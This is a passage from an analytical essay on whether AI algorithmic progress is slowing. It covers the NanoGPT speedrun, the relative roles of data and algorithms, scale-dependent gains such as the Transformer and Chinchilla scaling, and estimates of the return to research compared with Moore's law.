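Only one of the first 20 records was an invention: the Muon optimiser, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. About a third of the later records were inventions. The early plunge therefore mostly reflects how far Karpathy's starting code was behind published research. The end of that plunge does not show that new ideas ran out, because contributors had barely begun to depend on them.

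Easy ideas also produced most of the improvement. METR rated most records as shallow or moderate, and together these account for a factor of 21 out of 31. The twelfth record, for instance, gained 30% in speed by switching to a newly released software library. But deep ideas appeared throughout, including two new mechanisms in records 58 and 62. If contributors had been exhausting the possibilities, we might expect only small adjustments by that stage. However, the ratings are one person's judgement, and failed attempts were not recorded.

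Progress is easier to measure on a small, fixed target. The hardware, data and goal never change, and every entry includes its code, so nobody has to guess how much compute it used. Gundlach finds that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, with faster execution adding only about 10%. Training time is therefore a good measure of algorithmic efficiency in this contest.

But results on this target provide little evidence about the largest models, because some tricks that help a tiny model are useless for them. Contributors also tune their entries to this exact loss on this exact text. Runs now take little over a minute, so the time spent loading data and starting the software matters more and more. The speedrun may eventually stall for such reasons while research elsewhere continues, so a stall would be weak evidence of a general slowdown. Steady gains are somewhat more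 informative, because they show that dozens of people could keep finding improvements on one heavily studied problem. The contest also leaves out post-training. Because it holds the training data fixed, it may exclude the most important source of progress.

### Better algorithms or better data

At 10-fold a year, algorithms would have become about a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. Ho finds that hard to believe, since the two models are not so different in design. Part of the explanation may be that some improvements help large models more than small ones. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) offers another explanation, attributing most of the gain to training data.

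Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, from 2025, which has practically the same architecture and training setup but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training included huge amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering material, much of it machine-generated and aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge compares the effect to intensive coaching for an exam, and suspects that Llama 2 still has more information about obscure internet forums from 2008. Developers buy training data from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI companies as far as Millidge could tell.

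Millidge concedes that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes such an experiment. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

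Together, the newest data and recipe gained 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is about a third of the 44-fold gain that multiplying their separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give. The researchers call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But their compute savings overlap a good deal, so the 12.0-fold gain is not data's separate contribution to the total.

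The combined rate is also well below the 3-fold rate in Ho's 2024 study. The researchers give several reasons. Their models were far too small to benefit from some inventions, their benchmarks were easy, and they left out machine-generated data and material written by experts. Small models also have limited capacity, so clean data probably matters more to them than to large ones. And many design improvements make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting a bigger model into memory, rather than saving compute. Experiments on tiny models don't measure this benefit.

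Gundlach is only partly persuaded that data explains most of the progress. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection of text ten times or more, which wastes compute, while later replications made a single pass over a larger one. Much of the apparent gain from better data may therefore come from using data better. Gundlach suspects that quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, contributed a factor of 2 to 4, but finds Millidge's argument more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as advanced mathematics. The speedrun is further evidence that data doesn't explain all of the progress, since its contributors made training more than 30 times faster without changing the data.

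If data was nonetheless a main source of progress, the gains from it may not last. Most of the collections in the Patel experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and picking the best pages from a fixed archive can't go on helping forever. These gains are temporary, like those from rising education in Jones's account of American growth. A LessWrong post that shared Millidge's essay predicts that progress will slow when data runs out between 2028 and 2031, though the essay itself does not make that forecast.

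Developers can also create new data. They pay doctors and scientists to write worked solutions, and they build simulated websites and computer systems in which models practise tasks. This doesn't draw on a fixed archive, but Millidge thinks that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. Progress through data would then last as long as spending on data could keep growing, much like progress through larger research staffs. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms themselves are starting to contribute more, such as the spread of Muon and new architectures from DeepSeek and Google, and this could make up for weaker gains from data.

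By 2026 there was no obvious sign that algorithmic improvements were running out. Ho notes that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

### Is any series slowing down?

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects seven public records of software improvement, up to August 2026. It looks for a speedup caused by AI and finds no clear one. The same data can be used to look for slowdowns.

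| Series | Recent progress | Compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (proved exponent) | from 2.3737 to 2.3713 between 2010 and 2024 | much slower: from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990 |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program | 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% faster in 2022–2025 | slower: some similar programs once doubled in speed every year |
| Record solutions to a library of optimisation problems | still active | largest waves in 2019–2020 |
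| Compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia | no new record since October 2023 | too few records to judge |
| Stockfish, a chess program | about 50 rating points a year | steady since 2013 |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | latest accepted record 23% faster | in line with earlier records |
| NanoGPT speedrun | regular gains since September 2025 | faster than in early 2025, slower than in 2024 |

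Two of the seven have clearly slowed, and both are mature problems outside AI training. The exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with matrix size, can't go below 2, so large improvements had to end at some point. Gurobi's weak result for 2025 comes from a single release. Algorithmic progress can fade after decades of success, as in these cases, but it can also hold steady for thirteen years, as it did with Stockfish.

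None of the series on training AI models shows a sustained slowdown. The 2024 study found no slowdown up to 2023, the cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell faster after 2024 than before, and progress in the speedrun stalled but then recovered. This is evidence against any claim that AI's algorithmic doubling times have already lengthened a great deal. It is much weaker evidence against the first premise, that each doubling takes more effort than the last, because many more people were working on these problems by the end.

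The evidence is thinnest for the most capable models. Their developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, and METR considers it plausible that they are making discoveries faster than the public record shows. They could equally be slowing down unnoticed. If the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at these companies had risen from 8 months to 12, it would still be within the range the 2024 study gave for the previous decade.

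## Do algorithmic gains depend on ever larger training runs?

Estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be lower when researchers keep the training run small. The number of operations needed to reproduce GPT-2 falls only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, while estimates that follow the best models as they grow start at about threefold. Part of the gap may come from scale-dependent improvements, new methods that save more compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word, is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of $10^{25}$.

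A developer that adopts a method whose efficiency advantage grows with scale, and keeps enlarging its training runs, will see its algorithmic efficiency rise every year, even if its researchers discover nothing else. That part of measured algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. It would end as soon as training runs stopped growing, whereas a slowdown in research effort can take years to show.

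Scaling laws show how a gain can grow. Suppose the loss that training can remove follows $L = kT^{-a}$ and a new method changes the exponent from $a_1$ to $a_2$. To match a run of size *T* with the new method, the old method needs a larger run, $T_{\text{old}}$. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T} = \text{constant} \times T^{\,a_2/a_1 - 1}$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same for training runs of every size. If the exponent rises from 0.06 to 0.08, the gain grows as the cube root of *T*, so a run a thousand times larger makes the gain ten times larger.

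### Looking for the missing gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In these experiments, they replaced one part of the model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

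Most of the changes saved little. The two largest gains, nearly 1.9-fold each, came from a better optimiser and a change in where the model rescales its internal numbers. A newer activation function gave 1.17-fold, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05-fold.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that undoing four of the changes at once would cause a 3.4-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.3-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each one contributed.

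Replacing an LSTM, the standard language model design before the Transformer, with a modern Transformer gave a 6.3-fold gain at this scale. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into units brought the total to about 60-fold, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at the smallest scale to 26-fold at a lower loss. By contrast, Transformers with newer and older components improved at almost the same rate as they grew. Most refinements since 2017 therefore seem to give a fixed gain, while the gain from the Transformer itself grows with scale.

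A second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from scaling laws instead of measuring it.

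The researchers then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the size that the trend across notable models gives for 2023. At that size, the gains multiply to

$$725 \text{ (Transformer)} \times 3.7 \text{ (Chinchilla)} \times 2.6 \text{ (everything else)} \approx 7{,}000$$

The two scale-dependent changes make up 89% of this total on a logarithmic scale. A November 2026 revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold and the share to 88%. It also lowers the estimate of average progress along that trend from 2.2-fold to about 2.1-fold a year.

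Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which means algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 20 months and 9 months respectively. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gets a similar ratio from the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025, with doubling times of about 7 months if training runs grow along the trend and 13 months if they stay at $10^{18}$ operations. Even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the switch to the Transformer, which can't happen again.

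### Growth without discoveries

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on which old method the new one is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that finds no new methods but trains the same kind of model, a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, on 4.2 times as much compute every year. Its algorithmic efficiency grows 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because that gain is always twofold.

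The gain grows by 63% with each 4.2-fold increase in compute, so it is roughly proportional to the cube root of compute. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same unchanging method would seem to improve by about 15% a year.

This weakens the case that rapid algorithmic progress shows ideas are still easy to find. If progress is measured against an old method, some of the growth comes from a single 2017 idea and heavy spending on chips. The estimated return to research (*r*) is then also too high, because its numerator includes growth that research did not produce.

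### How strong is the evidence?

The weakest step is the extrapolation from experiments of roughly $10^{17}$ operations to a training run about a hundred thousand times larger. A small error in the exponents would produce a large error in the 725-fold gain. Few people have tried to scale up an LSTM well, so better settings might narrow its gap with the Transformer. Similarly, an older optimiser that had looked hopeless for Transformers came much closer to newer ones once researchers found the right settings. Earlier experiments on translation and language modelling found little difference in exponents between designs, though a study of speech models found that Transformers improved faster with scale.

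The low rate for small models is fairly secure, since it agrees with both the record of reproducing GPT-2 and the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website. The claim that two inventions account for the rest is more tentative.

Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale, because they treat mixtures of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that give very different estimates of this gain, 7-fold at $10^{22}$ operations and 20-fold at $10^{20}$, but both find that it grows with scale.

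Gains from better data may instead shrink as training runs grow. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training text helps small runs but helps less as runs grow, until not filtering at all works best. If that is right, the large gains from newer data in small experiments would partly disappear in big ones.

None of these experiments covers post-training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can only work if the model sometimes gets the answer right, so it probably needs a model above a certain size. Forethought thinks gains here likely depend strongly on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training that also affect the result.

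### Two ways to combine algorithms and compute

Most forecasts multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues set that formula beside one in which algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them:

$$C = A \times T \qquad\qquad C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here *C* is an index of capability, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose training compute stays at 100 units, while algorithmic efficiency starts at 10 and triples every year.

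| Year | Algorithmic efficiency (A) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

Under the first formula, capability triples every year as long as research does. Under the second, capability stops growing at $T^2$, or 10,000, in the third year, and the better algorithms of year 4 go unused. If the developer then tripled its compute to 300 units, capability would triple to 243,000 under the first formula and rise ninefold to 90,000 under the second.

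Past data may not be enough to tell the two apart. They give identical results until *A* overtakes *T*. After that, a researcher who calculates algorithmic efficiency in the usual way, by dividing *C* by *T*, would get *T* itself. This would look like steady algorithmic progress at exactly the rate compute was growing.

Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models, though a formula with no scale dependence looks unlikely. They offer the second formula as an extreme case, and the evidence suggests that the truth lies between the two. If the Transformer's advantage grows as the cube root of compute, freezing compute would stop that advantage from growing but would not cap gains from new methods.

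Forethought discusses the implications for a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about two years a run within the cap could match one that would need ten times as much compute today. At 1.5-fold a year, this would take almost six years. The lower rate comes from small models, so it may not hold for runs near the cap, but the cap would probably stay effective for longer than the usual threefold estimate suggests.

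### Do researchers find what they look for?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to make large runs. This would be an example of what economists call directed technical change, in which researchers look for ways to use whatever is becoming abundant. A laboratory with little compute has no reason to look for a method that helps only in enormous runs, and couldn't test one. If compute stopped growing, researchers might try to get more out of runs of a fixed size, as many academic laboratories already do. The past rate of algorithmic progress at fixed scale would then underestimate the future rate.

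The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to the view that algorithmic gains don't depend on ever larger training runs, since its contributors improved training on a small, fixed target much faster than 1.5-fold a year. But most of that improvement came from catching up with existing techniques, and progress was far slower afterwards. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek as a developer with limited hardware whose methods reached frontier performance without frontier compute. Its case shows that a shortage of hardware can redirect research, though DeepSeek's training runs were still far larger than the speedrun's.

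Freezing compute could also make new methods harder to discover. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about sixfold at $10^{15}$ operations, and a method with a smaller advantage could easily lose to an older one that researchers had tuned for years. At large scale, such a method is easy to notice. Forethought remarks that even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Redirecting research would not fully solve this problem, because some of the best methods might look useless at every scale available to researchers.

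Forethought adds that if each scale of compute makes a different set of methods worthwhile, past progress at small scale is weak evidence of how many improvements remain at today's scale. There could be fewer than before or many more.

### Davidson's reply

Scale dependence matters most to people who expect a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve algorithms without new chips. Their models predict one only if research has a high return at fixed compute. Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate the usual estimates, but argues that the error is small if companies measure progress from one model to the next rather than since the LSTM.

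Suppose a company trains a model on $1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one on $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed $10 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match the new model. The apparent gain is

$$\frac{10 \times 10^{25}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

To find the gain at constant compute, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match this smaller model, the gain is

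$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{25}}{1 \times 10^{25}} = 2.5$$

The correction lengthens the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about 7 months to 9 and lowers the estimated return to research by about a quarter. This matters, but it is much smaller than the effect of measuring progress against an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM.

Measuring more often would reduce the error further. If the company compared models every three months, compute would grow only about 1.3-fold between comparisons, and only the methods introduced in those three months would benefit from the increase. If new methods arrived evenly over the year, the overstatement would shrink from about a third to less than a tenth.

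Davidson's arithmetic is sound, but the numbers are invented, and Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress. The reply also doesn't support the published threefold estimate, which comes from more than a decade of models and includes the switch to the Transformer. And it covers only how to measure methods that researchers have already found. If researchers can't spot the best new methods in small runs, progress at constant compute could still be slower than Davidson's corrected figure.

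### The data that would decide it

A company could settle much of this by training models with each year's methods at several sizes and publishing the results with the compute used. If the 2026 methods beat the 2025 methods by nearly as much on the 2025 budget as on the 2026 budget, most of the measured progress would remain if compute were frozen. If the gain were 3.3-fold on the 2026 budget but 1.2-fold on the 2025 budget, most of it would depend on larger runs. Davidson asks companies for this comparison. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales and for the training compute of models released since 2024.

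A developer could also test whether researchers would adapt by limiting a team to training runs of a fixed size for a year or two and measuring how fast its methods improved. Comparing old methods at different scales can't show this, because the researchers who invented them weren't trying to work within a permanent limit.

Companies have started to publish part of the data. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The OpenAI series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

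A loss curve alone can't show whether better methods or larger runs caused such a jump. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks both did. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a postponed increase in compute at the same time. Separating the two effects would require knowing each model's training compute and the scaling curve of its methods. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, where scale dependence is least understood.

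## How much more research effort does each AI gain require?

To tell whether ideas are getting harder to find, researchers have to measure both the gains in algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind them. They usually combine the two in the return to research (*r*), which in balanced growth is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

In balanced growth, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research effort as the doubling before it, where *r* is the return to research. That is four times as much if *r* is 0.5, twice as much if *r* is 1, and only 1.15 times as much if *r* is 5, as it was for chips.

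### Records from other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software. For four of them, they had only an average rate of improvement over a single period of 4 to 21 years. They measured research effort by counting the people publishing on the subject, using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their central estimates.

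| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Return to research (90% range) | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.5 times |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 1.2 times |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.9 times |

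The ranges are wide, and they probably still understate the uncertainty. Erdil and colleagues started by allowing values of *r* from about 0.03 to 37, then narrowed the range with a single observation per field. One observation can't show whether the research equation fits the field. Author counts may also be poor measures of effort, and defining the field differently would change the result.

Some of the rates of improvement are rough too. The figure for reinforcement learning concerns how much practice a system needs, not how much compute. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Erdil and colleagues inferred their two-year doubling time indirectly, from a study which found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware and an assumption that hardware doubled every two years.

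The data are much better for the chess program Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. As their measure of research effort, they used the number of tests developers completed each day on a shared testing platform. They fitted the research equation to the whole series, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to judge positions with a small neural network. Their best estimate of *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much effort as the last.

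Dividing the two growth rates (55% a year for efficiency and 23% for tests) would have given an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut works only in balanced growth, and the fitted values imply that Stockfish was far from it. With a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, growing effort should have raised the growth rate by about 9% a year while harder ideas lowered it by about 26%. Progress should therefore have been slowing, but METR's collection of software records shows steady rating gains for Stockfish since 2013, so the fitted values may be wrong too. The gap between the two values of *r* matters because most estimates for current AI rely on the same shortcut.

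A good measure of effort should at least help explain progress, and the number of tests does so for Stockfish. If the number of tests made no difference, including it would improve the fit this much by chance only about four times in a thousand. But developers may run more tests when the program looks promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

The data for the US economy fail the same test. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on TFP. Research effort and TFP rose so closely together that 67 years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would. The economy's *r* of about 0.3 therefore depends on assuming that research effort affects TFP, which most people would grant but the data don't establish.

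### How Forethought reaches a range of 1 to 4

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built on these estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define *r* as the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. In steady exponential growth, total research grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so this definition matches the one above.

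Of the software fields, they consider computer vision the most relevant to leading AI systems, and they report that preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a similar or higher *r* for language models. As a rough check, they also estimate *r* for computer science as a whole. The median family of algorithms has improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States have grown by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

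Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments, each of up to a factor of two. One is for post-training and faster execution, whose gains multiply those from better training algorithms. The other is for new capabilities, which efficiency measures largely miss. They settle on a range of about 1 to 4, which is a judgement, since applying both adjustments in full would raise vision's 1.4 to 5.6.

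The adjustments also change what *r* measures. Forethought wants to know how fast the useful output of AI systems grows, which includes gains from new abilities that save no training compute. The lower, unadjusted figures are more relevant to the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency.

Finally, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. In the past, growing compute let researchers run more experiments and look for methods at scales nobody had tried. The lower range spans 1, the threshold that determines whether AI systems doing all the research could keep progress accelerating by themselves.

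These estimates count only people, which makes a large difference. In the vision data, the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If experimental compute grew fourfold a year, close to the growth in training compute for notable models, and is given two thirds of the weight, then research effort grew about 3.1-fold a year and *r* drops from 1.4 to 0.8. The fourfold figure is a guess for this field, but if labs' compute has grown faster than their staff, an estimate based on staff alone overstates how productive research is.

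### What AI companies put into research

To combine people with computers, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

$$g_R = S_L\,g_L + S_E\,g_E + S_K\,g_K$$

*L* stands for human researchers, *E* for experimental compute and *K* for the compute that runs AI systems doing research. The *S* terms are their shares of spending, which add up to 1, and the *g* terms are their growth rates.

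Spending shares are useful because a well-run company moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. At that point, if experimental compute takes 60% of the budget, 10% more compute adds about 6% to research effort. If the company spends its money badly, the shares only reflect what its managers think each input is worth.

Staff numbers are the easiest research input to find, but they are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2022 and 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports annual growth factors of 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind.

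These figures include all employees. Epoch AI notes that many OpenAI employees work in support roles, while Google employees in similar roles may not be counted as AI staff. Epoch AI also studied job postings and found that sales and related work had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Postings don't always lead to hires, but research staff may well have grown more slowly than total staff.

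For computing, the usual starting point is Epoch AI's estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of released models. The estimate is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI put its training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, for a total of $5 billion.

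Epoch AI then subtracted the estimated cost of the final runs. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The 90% figure is a share of spending, and Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Experiments therefore probably account for less than 90% of operations.

A single year's estimate of experimental compute can't show how fast it is growing, so researchers use substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues use the world's stock of AI computing power, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown more slowly, by 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also reports that spending on compute is rising about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, though these figures include the cost of serving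 customers.

OpenAI's R&D computing seems to have grown more slowly than its total spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation in 2025 as in 2024, the amount of computing rose about 2.5-fold. Growth could have sped up since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

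Researchers could adjust a company's whole research budget for prices in the same way, without using the weights. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard price index suits AI research, because the price of computing falls quickly while salaries don't.

The spending shares come mostly from two smaller companies. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Compute was therefore 75% of combined spending at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, so compute's share was at least 59%. Weighting people at one third and compute at two thirds is a reasonable compromise, though R&D compute includes final training runs and the staff figures include people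 who do no research.

### Dividing progress by effort

Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple every year, and that AI labour is too small to count. For the growth of algorithmic efficiency they use the threefold estimate from Ho and colleagues. This gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{S_L \ln 3 + S_E \ln 3} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

Because both inputs grow at the same rate, the unknown spending shares drop out. This is convenient, but threefold is at the top of the range for staff. Suppose instead that staff doubles every year and compute grows 2.5-fold, with weights of one third and two thirds:

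$$g_R = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2.5 \approx 0.84, \qquad r = \frac{1.10}{0.84} \approx 1.3$$

With Anthropic's faster growth, 2.4-fold for staff and fourfold for compute, *r* would be 0.9. The estimate is therefore somewhat sensitive to uncertainty about the inputs, but far more sensitive to uncertainty about algorithmic progress. The table gives *r* for some of the published rates of algorithmic progress and three rates of growth in research effort.

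| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Effort doubles | Effort triples | Effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small, fixed training runs) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold (largest runs, pretraining only) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold (usual working figure) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 guess, with post-training) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more than five times as much research as the last if *r* is 0.4, but only about 1.4 times as much if *r* is 2.1. Which row to use depends partly on the question. The first row is closer to what research would achieve if training runs stopped growing, while the third and fourth include some gains that came from larger runs. Davidson's hypothetical company would have to lower its estimate by about a quarter to remove those gains.

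The calibration also mixes periods. The threefold rate of progress describes 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022. Research effort may have grown more slowly in the 2010s, when fewer investors were interested, which would put *r* above 1. If effort grew 1.9-fold a year, as the number of computer vision authors did, *r* would be 1.7. Using input and output data from the same company over the same years would avoid this problem, but no company has published both.

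Estimates of research effort increasingly need to count AI labour. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Epoch AI estimated in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Suppose AI labour makes up 5% of research spending on average and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples. Research effort then grows about 3.6-fold instead of threefold, and for the same algorithmic progress, the estimate of *r* would fall from 1 to 0.86.

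That fall could be misleading, however, because dividing the growth rates soon after a surge in effort underestimates *r*. The shortcut is therefore less reliable for 2026 than for the steadier years before it. An *r* of about 1 is still a sensible central estimate for algorithmic efficiency, and values from 0.5 to 2 are quite plausible.

### Comparison with Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues would divide AI's growth rate by its research effort each year. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling, that research effort triples too, and that effort in the first year is 1:

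| Year | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 9 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 27 | 0.04 |

AI research productivity falls by two thirds a year, halving every 7.6 months. In chip research, productivity took ten years to halve. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell 18-fold over 43 years, a drop that AI research would match in about two years and eight months at its current rate.

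The fall is steep partly because AI advances so quickly, since research productivity falls at the rate $\beta g_A$. If λ is 1, the continuous rates are

$$0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.07 \ \text{(chips)} \qquad\qquad 1 \times 1.10 = 1.10 \ \text{(AI)}$$

The rate is about 16 times as high in AI as in chips. Faster progress accounts for a factor of about three, and stronger diminishing returns account for a factor of five, since *r* is 5 for chips and 1 for AI.

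Part of that difference may come from how economists count effort. Dividing research budgets by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, ignores falls in the price of equipment. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose 1.8-fold in a year. If wages rose 5%, the budget would have paid for 1.7 times as many people, so research productivity would have fallen by about 40% instead of two thirds. With threefold algorithmic progress, *r* would be about 2. But this calculation uses one company's projected budget and leaves out its staff. The same calculation with Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending gives an *r* of 0.8.

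Forethought also compares software with hardware using an earlier estimate by Davidson that the price of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of total R&D spending, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. Price may be a fairer standard than transistor density, because cheaper computing and better algorithms both reduce the cost of training the same model. Forethought thinks the hardware figures may be somewhat too high and describes software, with an *r* of 1 to 4, as not very different.

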